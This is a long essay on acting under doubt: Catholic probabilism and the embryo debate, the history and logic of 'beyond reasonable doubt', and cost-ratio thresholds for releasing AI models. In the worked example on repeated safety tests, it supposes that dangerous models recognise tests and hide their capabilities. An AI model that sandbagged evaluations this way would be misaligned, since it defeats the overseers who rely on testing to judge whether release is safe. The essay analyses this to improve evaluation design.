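The standard examples involving a risk to life were the hunter and a druggist who has reason to think that one of several similar bottles contains poison. The druggist may not dispense from any of them. Tauer quotes the moralist Henry Davis, who thought that other people have a right to be spared the risk of harm as well as the harm itself.

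Many theologians explained these cases by distinguishing doubt about a rule, like the merchant's, from doubt about a fact, like the druggist's. The druggist knows that he may not poison his customers and is unsure only about what is in the bottles. He cannot appeal to the principle that a doubtful law does not bind, because the law against poisoning is certain.

The distinction explains much but not everything, because probabilists also applied their rule to some doubts of fact, such as what time it was. A Catholic with solid reason to think Friday had not yet begun could eat meat. (He had to be consistent, so a priest could not treat Friday as probably over in order to eat meat and as probably not over in order to put off his Friday prayers.) The druggist's case is different because other people's lives depend on the fact, whereas a man who eats meat after mistaking the time breaks a Church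 rule in good faith and hurts nobody.

The exception therefore applied most clearly when the doubt was about a fact and someone else was at risk. A twentieth-century dispute over abortion centered on whether it also applied when someone else was at risk but the doubt was about the rule.

### The hard case of the early embryo

The *Declaration on Abortion*, issued in 1974 by the Vatican's Sacred Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, left open when the soul enters the embryo, which in Catholic teaching is when a human being begins to exist. But it held that even if there is doubt about whether the embryo is already a person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder".

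This looks like the tutiorism that Alexander VIII had condemned, since no amount of evidence that an early embryo is not a person would make destroying it permissible, but Tauer rejects that charge. She thinks the Congregation was treating the matter as a doubt of fact in which a life is at risk, so that a doctor performing an abortion is like the hunter firing into the bush.

Seven years before the declaration, the Jesuit Thomas Wassmer agreed that the doubt was factual but denied that the exception was absolute. In one of his examples, a dying patient has almost no chance of regaining consciousness. Most Catholic moralists would let doctors stop burdensome treatment, although the prognosis might be wrong and continuing would be safer for the patient. Wassmer argued that if a small factual risk to life can be acceptable there for a serious reason, it might also be acceptable in early pregnancy,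 for example after a rape.

Tauer herself argues that the doubt is about how far the rule against killing extends, not about a fact. In every traditional example of factual doubt that she found, somebody could in principle settle the doubt by observation, by looking in the bush or testing the bottle. No observation could show whether an embryo has a soul, and the Congregation itself said that nobody could ever prove that the soul was absent. The Church had long relied on probable opinions to settle doubts about the rule's extent, in deciding when people may kill in self-defense, in war or as a punishment.

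She then argues that there are solid reasons to think an early embryo has no soul. For about two weeks it can split into twins, and two embryos can merge into one, but on the Catholic view a soul cannot split or merge. So the traditional methods would permit some early abortions, especially for serious reasons.

The weak point is the test of observation. It is hard to see why a risk to a possible person should become more acceptable because nobody can ever find out whether the person is there. If a permanent fog covered the bush, the hunter still should not shoot. Tauer also borrows the principle that someone whose existence is uncertain has only uncertain rights. But the existence of the child in the bush is uncertain too, so the principle seems to let the hunter fire.

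There is also a difficulty within the tradition. A 1679 decree condemned, among other propositions, the view that a girl may have an abortion before the fetus has a soul if she would otherwise be killed or disgraced. Probabilists did not count an opinion as probable once an authoritative decision had set it aside. The decree's mild wording leaves some room for argument, but little for the serious reasons Tauer has in mind.

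Her best argument is that the Congregation's reasoning would forbid too much, which is an old and strong objection to tutiorism. Serious philosophers have argued that the rule against killing covers chimpanzees, dolphins and pigs, and Peter Singer has recommended giving the pig the benefit of the doubt. If any chance that a being falls under the rule creates a strict duty not to kill it, Catholics may not eat pork. Tauer allows that Singer may have a point but knows of no Catholic moralist who accepts a duty that broad.

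Two of her precedents count against her in another way. To show that the Church used probable opinions even where basic rights were at stake, she cites the castration of boys to preserve their voices for choirs, which 32 popes accepted over 300 years, and various forms of slavery. She agrees that the opinions permitting these practices were wrong. The precedents do show that the tradition let doubts about a rule count against the people at risk, but also how badly this can turn out when those people have no say in which authorities to trust.

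### When one dissenter is enough

Suppose ten experts have examined an AI model. Nine think it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the tenth, who is the most distinguished, thinks it could not. Even a probabilist who gave her as much authority as Liguori would not let the developer release the model on her word. Everyone agrees that one may not give strangers the means of mass killing, so the doubt is about a fact, and other people will suffer if she is wrong. Her dissent is still useful, because she may be able to propose a test that would persuade the others.

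If instead nine experts think the model harmless and one gives a specific reason to think it dangerous, the same exception favors holding the model back until someone has answered her argument. A lone warning can therefore count where a lone reassurance does not. But if every warning counted, the most nervous expert would decide every case, which is the problem that drove theologians away from tutiorism. The probabilists' conditions for a permissive opinion are just as useful for a warning. The expert should know the subject, have reached the view independently, and have an argument that withstands the replies to it.

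The case for relying on a single dissenting expert to permit an act is strongest when the experts agree about the facts but disagree about whether a rule forbids it, and when the people who would suffer from a mistake have chosen to take the risk. Suppose nine ethicists think it wrong for adult volunteers to test a risky vaccine on themselves, and a tenth has a good argument that it is permissible. It seems reasonable to let the volunteers follow the tenth. If they planned to test the vaccine on their neighbors without asking, she would have to persuade many people besides the volunteers.

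## Proof beyond reasonable doubt

Theologians argued for centuries about how serious a doubt must be before it forbids an act. In criminal courts in the English-speaking world, a doubt bars a conviction if it is reasonable, which roughly means that there is a reason for it beyond the thought that anything is possible. The prosecution must remove every such doubt to win a conviction.

People sometimes apply this standard to technologies, as when they call a product innocent until proved guilty. But the standard can favor either releasing a technology or withholding it, depending on which we compare to a conviction.

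### The standard in court

In July 1784, Richard Corbett stood trial for arson at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. As Gallanis recounts, the judge told the jury that a reasonable doubt "ought to decide in favor of the prisoner". In 1786, the jury at Joseph Rickards's murder trial heard much the same instruction and found him guilty, and the court sentenced him to death. In *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously*, the American judge Newman (2019) cites earlier examples from 1782 and 1783, and a forgery trial of 1796 in which the judge warned the jurors not to expect "mathematical demonstration".

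Lawyers in the late eighteenth century disagreed about whether the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" helped the defense or the prosecution. Defense counsel in the Irish treason trials of 1798 asked for it because they thought it would make conviction harder. Some prosecutors wanted it too, because they feared that juries would otherwise demand proof beyond all doubt. Both could be right, since the phrase makes conviction less likely with jurors who would convict on a strong suspicion and more likely with jurors who would acquit on any possibility of innocence.

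Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) note that criminal courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now all require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts had long used this standard, but the U.S. Supreme Court first made it an explicit constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970). In that case, a New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof was not beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but answered, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." A preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, means only that the claim is more likely true than false. The judge sent the boy to a training school, where he could have been held for six years.

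The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the state must prove every fact that makes up the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, whether the accused is an adult or a child. A convicted person may lose his liberty and will lose his good name, and the public needs to be confident that courts do not condemn innocent people.

Justice Harlan agreed with the result and added a more general explanation. Nobody in a courtroom can know for certain what happened, so the judge or jury will sometimes be wrong. A lower standard of proof would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. The standard should therefore depend on how bad each mistake is. In a dispute over money, a mistake in favor of either party is about equally bad, so the balance of probabilities is enough. Harlan thought American society considers it far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one,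 and so demands much more proof in criminal cases.

"Clear and convincing" evidence falls between these two standards. In Addington v. Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court listed deportation and the loss of citizenship among the cases that call for it. Some courts also require it in fraud lawsuits, because a finding of fraud can damage a person's reputation as well as cost him money.

### How sure is sure enough

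Jurors who want to know what "reasonable doubt" means often get no answer. Gallanis quotes a 1992 ruling by the Illinois Supreme Court that neither judges nor lawyers should try to define it. According to the Illinois judge Shapiro, some jurisdictions allow a definition, some require one, and others forbid it on the theory that the meaning is obvious. In *A Reasonable Doubt About "Reasonable Doubt"*, Shealy (2013) criticizes the US Supreme Court for allowing all three approaches, and even letting courts refuse when the jury asks for help. He quotes an exasperated trial judge who told the jurors, "who are we to tell you what is reasonable and what is not?"

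The definitions that judges do give also have problems. One popular definition of a reasonable doubt is one that would make a sensible person hesitate before an important decision in his own life. When Newman asked people how they understood this, some said they would acquit if they felt such a doubt. Others said they hesitate before nearly every important decision, so they would only look at the evidence again and might still convict.

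The former judge Richard Posner is less worried. In The New Republic's *Convictions*, he argues that we easily use many words that nobody can usefully define, such as "time", and that jurors understand well enough that they need a high degree of confidence. This is probably true, but "high" could cover a wide range of confidence levels. First Things' *The Shadow of a Doubt* says a puzzling standard may at least make jurors pause before they convict, but warns that they could apply it inconsistently.

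Several people have tried to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a probability. Newman reports that Professor Rita James Simon sent 1,200 federal and state judges a questionnaire asking what probability the phrase meant. The median answer was 8.8 and the mean was 8.9, evidently on a scale of ten. Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that he would require at least 95 percent. Professor James Franklin proposed only a minimum, 80 percent.

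If a jury's confidence were always accurate, convicting people at exactly 80 percent would mean convicting one innocent person for every four guilty ones. At 95 percent, it would be one for every 19. These differing figures come from judges and scholars, but jurors decide many trials. In Addington, the Court said there were no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards.

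Newman dislikes the word "probability" here because the accused either committed the crime or didn't, and past events are no longer a matter of chance. He would instead tell jurors to imagine a scale of certainty from 0 to 100 and to convict at 95 or more. In practice, this seems little different from using probability. We can sensibly say there is a 70 percent chance that a letter arrived yesterday, meaning we are fairly but not completely sure.

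### Whitman and the frightened jurors

Whitman argues that the reasonable-doubt rule grew out of the safer-way rule. A Christian juror who took the safer-way rule literally could hardly convict anyone of a capital crime, since some doubt almost always remains. Jurors had frightening reasons to take it literally. In History News Network, Whitman quotes an English pamphlet warning that a juror who convicts someone exposes himself to God's vengeance on his family, trade, body and soul.

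The philosopher William Paley complained in 1785 that timid juries were harming the community. These jurors thought they could not condemn a man with a safe conscience while there was "the minutest possibility of his innocence". On Whitman's theory, the reasonable doubt rule, which now protects defendants, began as a way to make convictions easier. Jurors had to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt, but judges used the rule to reassure them that they could dismiss a mere scruple and convict without fear for their souls.

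Whitman attributes the phrase's timing to the American Revolution. Courts had been sending many convicts to the American colonies instead of executing them, and the Revolution ended this practice. A guilty verdict became more likely to lead to execution, so jurors needed more persuading to convict.

A legal procedure can establish facts, which Whitman calls factual proof, or it can help people live with having passed judgment, which he calls moral comfort. Some procedures give comfort by moving responsibility to somebody else, as when a judge leaves the verdict to a jury. Others let the judge deny that the act is really his. Augustine wrote in the early fifth century that when a man is justly killed, "it is the law that kills him, not you", and medieval canon lawyers repeated the line for judges.

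Good evidence is comforting too, because a juror who has seen strong proof of guilt has less to fear. But a procedure can be comforting without improving accuracy, and this is easy to miss outside the courtroom as well. Suppose a company hires an outside firm to review an AI model before launch. If the firm can run its own tests, and the company will cancel the launch if they go badly, the review helps to establish whether the model is dangerous. A review that only confirms that the staff completed a checklist may reassure the executives, but they learn nothing new about the model. One can distinguish the two kinds of review by asking what finding would have stopped the launch.

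### Objections to Whitman's history

Whitman argues that trial by ordeal, which the jury replaced in England, was mainly a way to escape responsibility for the judgment. His argument assumes that people mostly knew who was guilty and were only afraid to say so. Gallanis replies with a case from Norfolk in 1198. Local jurors accused a woman of a killing, and after the ordeal cleared her, they reported a rumor that three men had done it. They can't have been certain about the woman, so the ordeal must have served partly to find out the truth. People would have known even less about who committed thefts, which were more common than killings.

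Posner objects that if everybody knew who was guilty, jurors had no reason to worry about condemning the innocent. Their fear makes sense only if the facts were in doubt, and then a rule about doubt would naturally concern the facts as well.

The dates are also a difficulty for Whitman's argument, because more than five centuries passed between the Church's ban on blessing ordeals in 1215 and the instructions of the 1780s. Posner points out that the fear of damnation was declining over that time. Jurors had also stopped relying on personal knowledge of a case and instead judged the evidence that the parties brought to court, which Gallanis thinks must have eased their anxiety. He adds that Whitman doesn't trace how the medieval teaching reached English writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, or how the Protestant Reformation changed ideas about bloodshed. When the American colonies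 closed to convicts, England turned to hard labor on prison ships and in houses of correction, punishments that were harsh but did not shed blood.

Judges may have been talking about reasonable doubt for years before anyone printed it, as the legal historian John Langbein has warned. Historians know about these trials mainly from pamphlets sold to the public, which publishers kept thin for much of the 1770s to save money. The reports grew longer from 1778, and between 1782 and 1790 the reporter Edmund Hodgson recorded many cases in exceptional detail.

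Langbein suspects the standard had more to do with lawyers, who were taking a growing part in criminal trials and developing rules to protect defendants. Posner adds that clever lawyers and unequal wealth made courts more likely to convict innocent people. But this explanation is also speculative. Langbein concedes that the sources do not show how lawyers and the standard were connected, and Rickards, whose jury heard the instruction, does not seem to have had a lawyer. Gallanis expects the full answer to involve several causes, including lawyers, and thinks the rule protects both the accused and the juror.

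Whitman's evidence makes it quite believable that some jurors were afraid, and Paley's complaint fits Whitman's theory very well. But the evidence doesn't show that judges chose the phrase because of that fear. Posner argues that even if they did, a rule can acquire a new purpose. Witnesses still swear to God that they will tell the truth, but the oath now works mainly by reminding them that they can go to prison for lying.

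### Two opposite defaults

To apply the standard to a technology, we must decide what corresponds to the conviction.

Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt can favor either withholding or releasing a model, depending on which act is treated as the punishment. If releasing a dangerous model is the grave act, like sending a man to his death, the developer must keep the model in-house until someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that it is safe. If the model is instead treated as the accused, withholding it is the punishment, and the developer releases it unless someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that it is dangerous.

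The table applies both versions to the Monday model, which may or may not be able to do the whole break-in. It again uses 95 percent as a convenient figure for the standard.

| Probability that the model can do it | Safety must be proved | Danger must be proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Release | Release |
| 20 percent | Withhold | Release |
| 70 percent | Withhold | Release |
| 98 percent | Withhold | Withhold |

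The two versions give different results whenever the probability is between 5 and 95 percent, which probably covers most of the cases that people argue about. The range is this wide because the standard is high, and a higher standard widens the range in which the result depends on who has the burden. On the balance of probabilities, moving the burden from one side to the other changes the result only when the evidence is exactly even, as it was for the coal miner Ondecko. With a standard of 80 percent, it changes the result anywhere between 20 and 80 percent.

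A panel of judges can widen the gap further. *Reasonable Doubt and Disagreement* (2018) examines whether a split among jurors means the prosecution has failed to meet the standard. If ten evaluators had to be unanimous, any one of them could block a release when safety must be proved, or force it when danger must be proved.

Whitman's history does not settle which version is right. On his account, the reasonable-doubt rule was for people about to do something terrible and irreversible, and a developer about to publish a model's weights resembles them more than the defendant does. But he also thinks the rule was meant to help them go ahead. A developer that followed it would have to prove safety but could ignore far-fetched fears that would stop a strict follower of the safer-way rule.

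### Does a technology deserve the benefit of the doubt?

A technology has no right to be presumed innocent. The Court in Winship wanted to protect the boy's liberty and reputation, but software has no comparable stake in the outcome. Posner mentions that early law convicted and destroyed objects that had killed someone, such as a runaway cartwheel, but nobody now thinks such objects had a right to a fair hearing.

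The better argument is that a ban on a model restricts the company that built it, the researchers who want to publish their work and everyone who would have used it. If a government can impose one on suspicion alone, it can suppress almost any invention. Officials should therefore have to produce some evidence before they interfere.

It doesn't follow that they should have to produce as much evidence as a prosecutor. The company could lose money and time, and on Harlan's reasoning a dispute over money calls only for the balance of probabilities. Some users may lose much more, for example if the model would have helped their doctors find a treatment. For them, the intermediate standard that courts use in deportation cases seems more fitting. The argument also applies only when somebody else imposes the restriction. A company that holds back its own model violates nobody's right to build or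 sell it, so it may act on any doubt.

The people a dangerous model might hurt also have liberties and interests, and most of them had no say in the decision. They, more than anyone else, resemble the innocent defendant, who may lose everything because of someone else's mistake. Posner defends the criminal standard partly by arguing that a wrongful acquittal usually does little harm, since it only slightly weakens deterrence and leaves one more offender at large. A wrongly released model could help thousands of offenders at once, so this argument does not support requiring critics to prove danger beyond reasonable doubt.

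Another of Posner's arguments favors putting the burden on developers. A heavy burden forces prosecutors to spend more on gathering evidence, which makes trials more accurate for the guilty and the innocent alike. A developer that must prove safety likewise has a reason to pay for better tests. It also already has the model, the engineers and the training records, while a regulator that must prove danger may have none of these. But the argument only works if more spending can produce the evidence, because otherwise a heavier burden just blocks the release.

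The main objection to demanding proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt is that hardly any general-purpose tool could meet that standard. An accurate test of the bicycle, for example, would have shown that somebody would die riding one.

### Facts and predictions

"Safe" and "dangerous" are poorly suited to proof in court because both words have to include a judgment of how much danger is tolerable. Nobody could reasonably doubt that a kitchen knife can kill a person. If that were enough to make a knife dangerous, even a rule that allows release unless danger is proven beyond reasonable doubt would take knives off the market.

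Criminal courts avoid much of this difficulty because the law lists the facts that make up each crime, and the jury decides whether each one is true. Courts are much less comfortable with judgments of value. *Reasonable Moral Doubt* (Atiq, 2022) discusses courts that refuse to apply any standard of proof to the moral questions in sentencing. These courts think "it would mean nothing" to ask whether a defendant deserves mercy beyond a reasonable doubt.

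A regulator could get around this by first deciding how much danger is acceptable. It might say that a model is too dangerous for general release if it can complete a certain kind of break-in more than once in a thousand attempts. The standard of proof would then apply only to whether the model exceeds that rate. But for rare and grave harms, tests often can't establish this, so the outcome depends on whether the default is to release or withhold the model.

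In Addington v. Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require proof beyond reasonable doubt for involuntary commitment to a mental hospital, partly because that standard suits "specific, knowable facts" better than psychiatrists' judgments. A state that had to meet it might never be able to commit anyone, and many people who badly needed treatment would go without it.

An AI model raises both kinds of question. Whether it can break into a particular test network is close to a knowable fact. Whether its release would lead to a disaster is more like whether Addington was dangerous, but it also depends on thousands of strangers whom nobody has examined. We could reasonably require proof beyond reasonable doubt of the capability, where possible, and weaker proof of the prediction.

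Newman asks less of jurors than the probabilists asked of experts, who had to back an opinion with an argument. He opposes telling jurors that a reasonable doubt is "a doubt based on reason", because he thinks they are entitled to acquit on a gut feeling and shouldn't look to the defendant for an explanation. These are good points about jurors, but expert evaluators can write down their concerns, and a developer that has to prove safety needs to know which concerns it must address.

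The Court had two further reasons for accepting less proof in Addington's case. It thought that wrongly releasing a sick person does not help him, because he is still ill. It also thought that a hospital could correct a mistaken commitment, because doctors and relatives continue to observe the patient and can speak up for him.

Both reasons also apply fairly well to AI models. Withholding a useful model does some harm, as leaving a patient untreated does, so there is reason not to demand near-certainty of safety before anyone may use it. A developer can also revisit a decision to withhold if it keeps testing, and it can end a trial with selected customers. But it can't take back published weights, so it would be sensible to ask for much stronger proof of safety before publication than before a trial.

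## A threshold set by the costs of the two errors

In the Winship case, Justice Harlan argued that the standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Decision theorists turn this idea into a formula. Anyone who can estimate the chance of danger and compare the losses from each kind of mistake can use it to calculate how much doubt is too much.

### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that a technology is dangerous, *H* the loss from wrongful release and *B* the loss from wrongful withholding. A company that releases the technology makes a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected loss, meaning the average over many such decisions, is *pH*. A company that withholds it makes a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the better choice when

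*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Both losses are differences between releasing and withholding. If criminals could do the same damage with an older model, that damage does not count toward *H*. Any good that a dangerous model does also reduces *H*. The economist Gans (2024) gives an equivalent rule in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If nobody expects to learn more, society should adopt AI when the probability of damage is below *b*/*d*, where *b* is the benefit and *d* is the damage before subtracting the benefit. His *d* therefore equals *B* + *H*.

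The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If wrongful release is ten times as bad as wrongful withholding, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, whether the losses are in thousands of dollars or billions. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Kaplow (2012) uses this point against the usual defense of the criminal standard. Courts and textbooks justify the standard by the high stakes of a criminal trial, but high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying both losses by the same number doesn't change the threshold. For the same reason, a developer who wants to justify caution has to argue that wrongful release would be much worse than wrongful withholding, not just that a great deal is at stake.

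### Blackstone's ratio and the two extremes

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". We can read this as a claim that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. On this reading, if *g* is the probability of guilt, a court should convict when 10(1 − *g*) < *g*, or when *g* is above 10/11 (about 91 percent). The English judge John Fortescue preferred a ratio of twenty to one (quoted in O'Toole 2015), which raises the threshold to 20/21, or about 95 percent.

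*Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* points out that nobody means the ten in Blackstone's principle literally. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) argues that the threshold for conviction should vary between crimes, because the harm of a wrongful conviction and the benefit of a correct one also vary. According to *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), Blackstone's principle became prominent largely because death was the only penalty for many crimes, which is a poor reason to apply it to lesser punishments.

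Kaplow mocks fixed ratios between the two errors by applying them to surgery. It would be absurd to tell surgeons that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy person, or the reverse, without asking how much the operation helps the sick and harms the healthy. A ratio for releasing technologies likewise needs to be justified by the benefits and harms of release.

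Different ratios correspond to several of the rules in earlier sections:

| *H*/*B* | Release if the probability of danger is below | Similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Presumption for release |
| 1 | 50% | Balance of probabilities |
| 10 | 9.1% | Blackstone's ratio |
| 19 | 5% | Proof of safety to 95% |
| Growing without bound | Closer and closer to 0 | Safer-way rule |

In the last row, the threshold eventually falls below any fixed probability of danger, so any real doubt is enough to justify withholding the technology. In the first row, only near-certainty of danger justifies withholding it.

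The ratio can be very large because *H* is enormous or because *B* is tiny. The hunter's *B* is only a deer, so the safer-way rule is nearly right for him. The ratio is much lower for the physician with no standard treatment to offer, who can reasonably accept a good deal of doubt.

The formula also gives the threshold that the safer-way argument lacked. Suppose that killing a walker is a million times as bad as losing a deer, and that one walker spends an hour a year in the forest. If a person in the forest has a one-in-1,000 chance of being hidden in the line of fire, one shot at a clearly visible deer has about a one-in-nine-million chance of killing the walker. The hunter may shoot, because that is below the threshold of one in a million.

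### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator expects 5 percent of new AI models to be dangerous. It has a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. After one test, 100 dangerous models and 8,550 safe ones have passed, so a model that passes has about a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the models that pass take a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 20 dangerous models and 7,695 safe ones pass both, and the chance that one of these is dangerous is about 0.26 percent.

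Whether this is low enough depends on the ratio of the two losses:

| Evidence | Chance of danger | *H*/*B* = 10 (threshold 9.1%) | *H*/*B* = 100 (0.99%) | *H*/*B* = 1,000 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| One pass | 1.2% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Two independent passes | 0.26% | Release | Release | Withhold |

A third independent pass would lower the chance to about 0.06 percent, which is low enough even for the highest ratio. But requiring three passes would wrongly hold back about 27 percent of the safe models.

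These results depend heavily on the tests making independent mistakes. Suppose the 100 dangerous models that passed the first test did so because they recognized it as a test and hid what they could do. If the second test has the same weakness, all 100 pass it too. The second test still wrongly rejects some safe models, so the chance that a model passing both tests is dangerous is about 1.3 percent, slightly higher than after one test. A regulator who assumed independence would think it was a fifth as high.

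Even a small blind spot shared by all the tests limits how far testing can lower the chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose that 2 percent of dangerous models can fool every test of this kind, and that each test catches 80 percent of dangerous models overall. The chance of danger then never falls below about 0.17 percent, however many tests a model passes. It starts to rise after the fourth pass, because some safe models fail each further test by accident, while the models that can fool the tests keep passing.

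*Too good to be true* (2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased toward the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks when five witnesses agree, and ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Honest witnesses sometimes make mistakes, so perfect agreement may mean the line-up is biased. A regulator in this position would learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one.

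### The value of waiting

With a ratio of 10, the formula favored releasing an untested model. That conclusion was premature, because the formula compares releasing now with withholding forever, and a company can also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be especially reluctant to do something irreversible. Economists call the extra value of being able to decide later "option value".

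In the invented example, at a ratio of 10, releasing the untested model is worth 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 10*B*, or 0.45*B*, compared with withholding it. Suppose the company instead runs one test, which delays the release and loses a tenth of the benefits, and releases the model only if it passes. This is worth 0.855 × 0.9*B* − 0.01 × 10*B*, or about 0.67*B*. Testing first is better even though the model was already below the threshold, unless the delay loses more than about 36 percent of the benefits.

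*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies waiting on a much larger scale. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the industries using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where a disaster would do least harm and add the others as confidence grows.

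The numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. If it happens, half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back, and each suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output. With the old technology improving at 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves at 3.8 percent.

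Surprisingly, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume the damage grows with the technology's capability. Another is that when a technology improves quickly, more of its value lies in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

The estimates of 40 and 60 years depend on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn, so a laboratory test would be a poor guide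 to the overall effect.

Learning by doing can justify release above the usual threshold. Suppose the benefit is 1 in each of two periods and the damage is 11, so the threshold without learning is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If a regulator thinks the chance of damage is 12 percent, adoption in the first period brings an expected loss of 0.32, but it also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. The regulator withdraws the technology if it is harmful and otherwise keeps it in use for the second period. If that period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, its expected gain is 0.79, which outweighs the loss. Adoption is worthwhile up to about a 16 percent chance of damage.

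Gans then asks how the prospect of learning changes early adoption when people can't reverse it. He calls a planner optimistic if the chance of damage is below *b*/*d* and pessimistic if it is above.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

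Restricted access to an AI model is mostly reversible, but publishing its weights is not. Even when a release is reversible, learning by doing makes sense only if society can survive the harm that results. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, harms that people may be able to repair. It would be reckless to release a model to find out whether it helps terrorists start a pandemic.

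### How a burden changes behavior beforehand

The worked example treated the share of dangerous models as fixed at 5 percent, but developers decide what to build partly based on what they expect a regulator to approve. Kaplow's main argument is that a burden of proof changes what people do before any case begins, and that most discussions of the subject ignore this.

When courts punish past conduct, a lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages useful ones, because people fear being wrongly punished. Doctors, for example, may avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits. A higher standard can even increase the number of wrongful convictions. If criminals commit more crimes because they expect to get away with them, the police will investigate more people, and more innocent people may end up on trial.

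Kaplow thinks licensing is simpler because the agency directly permits or forbids future conduct. In his analysis, which is close to the threshold formula, the agency should tighten its rule until the harm prevented by refusing a few more dangerous applicants no longer exceeds the benefit lost by refusing more safe ones. Statisticians have used similar reasoning to choose thresholds for drug trials. The balance of probabilities leaves out how much harm a dangerous applicant would do. Kaplow's shorter paper, *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, also mentions product launches as private decisions that need a burden of proof.

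A licensing rule can affect who applies, since some developers will decide that a costly application isn't worth making. Suppose that, in the invented example, a strict rule persuades the makers of four-fifths of the dangerous models to fix or abandon them. Then only about 1 percent of the models that reach the regulator are dangerous, and passing one test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.23 percent. One test is now enough at a ratio of 100. If the rule instead drives away half of the safe models and none of the dangerous ones, the share of dangerous models rises to about 9.5 percent. A regulator should therefore consider which developers a rule would discourage, as well as how accurately it would sort the models that are submitted.

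### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In the 1940s, before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. The case is hard for the formula because the possible loss was about as large as a loss can be and nobody could learn about it from a smaller accident.

The physicist Emil Konopinski and his colleagues analyzed whether fusing nitrogen nuclei could sustain a reaction that spread through the atmosphere. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks they refuted the possibility fairly definitively. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to keep going, and that it was even less likely to consume the whole atmosphere. But they noted a "distant probability" that it could spread in a more complicated way than they had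 assumed. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they considered further work highly desirable. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, and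 that he regarded a risk of about this size as the most he could accept.

Treating three in a million as a threshold implies that a catastrophe would be about 333,000 times as bad as giving up a safe bomb. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1945, so counting only their deaths, Compton was valuing the test at about 7,000 lives. Someone who expected the bomb to shorten the war could easily defend that value or a higher one, but also counting all the people who would never be born would make the acceptable risk far lower.

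*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that if the laboratory had postponed the test, the president would have begun negotiations at Potsdam without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb. That disadvantage mattered, but it was very small compared with the end of life on Earth, so even a slight chance that more work would uncover a real danger could have justified a delay.

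A careful calculation can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

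(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.001), or just over one in a million.

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

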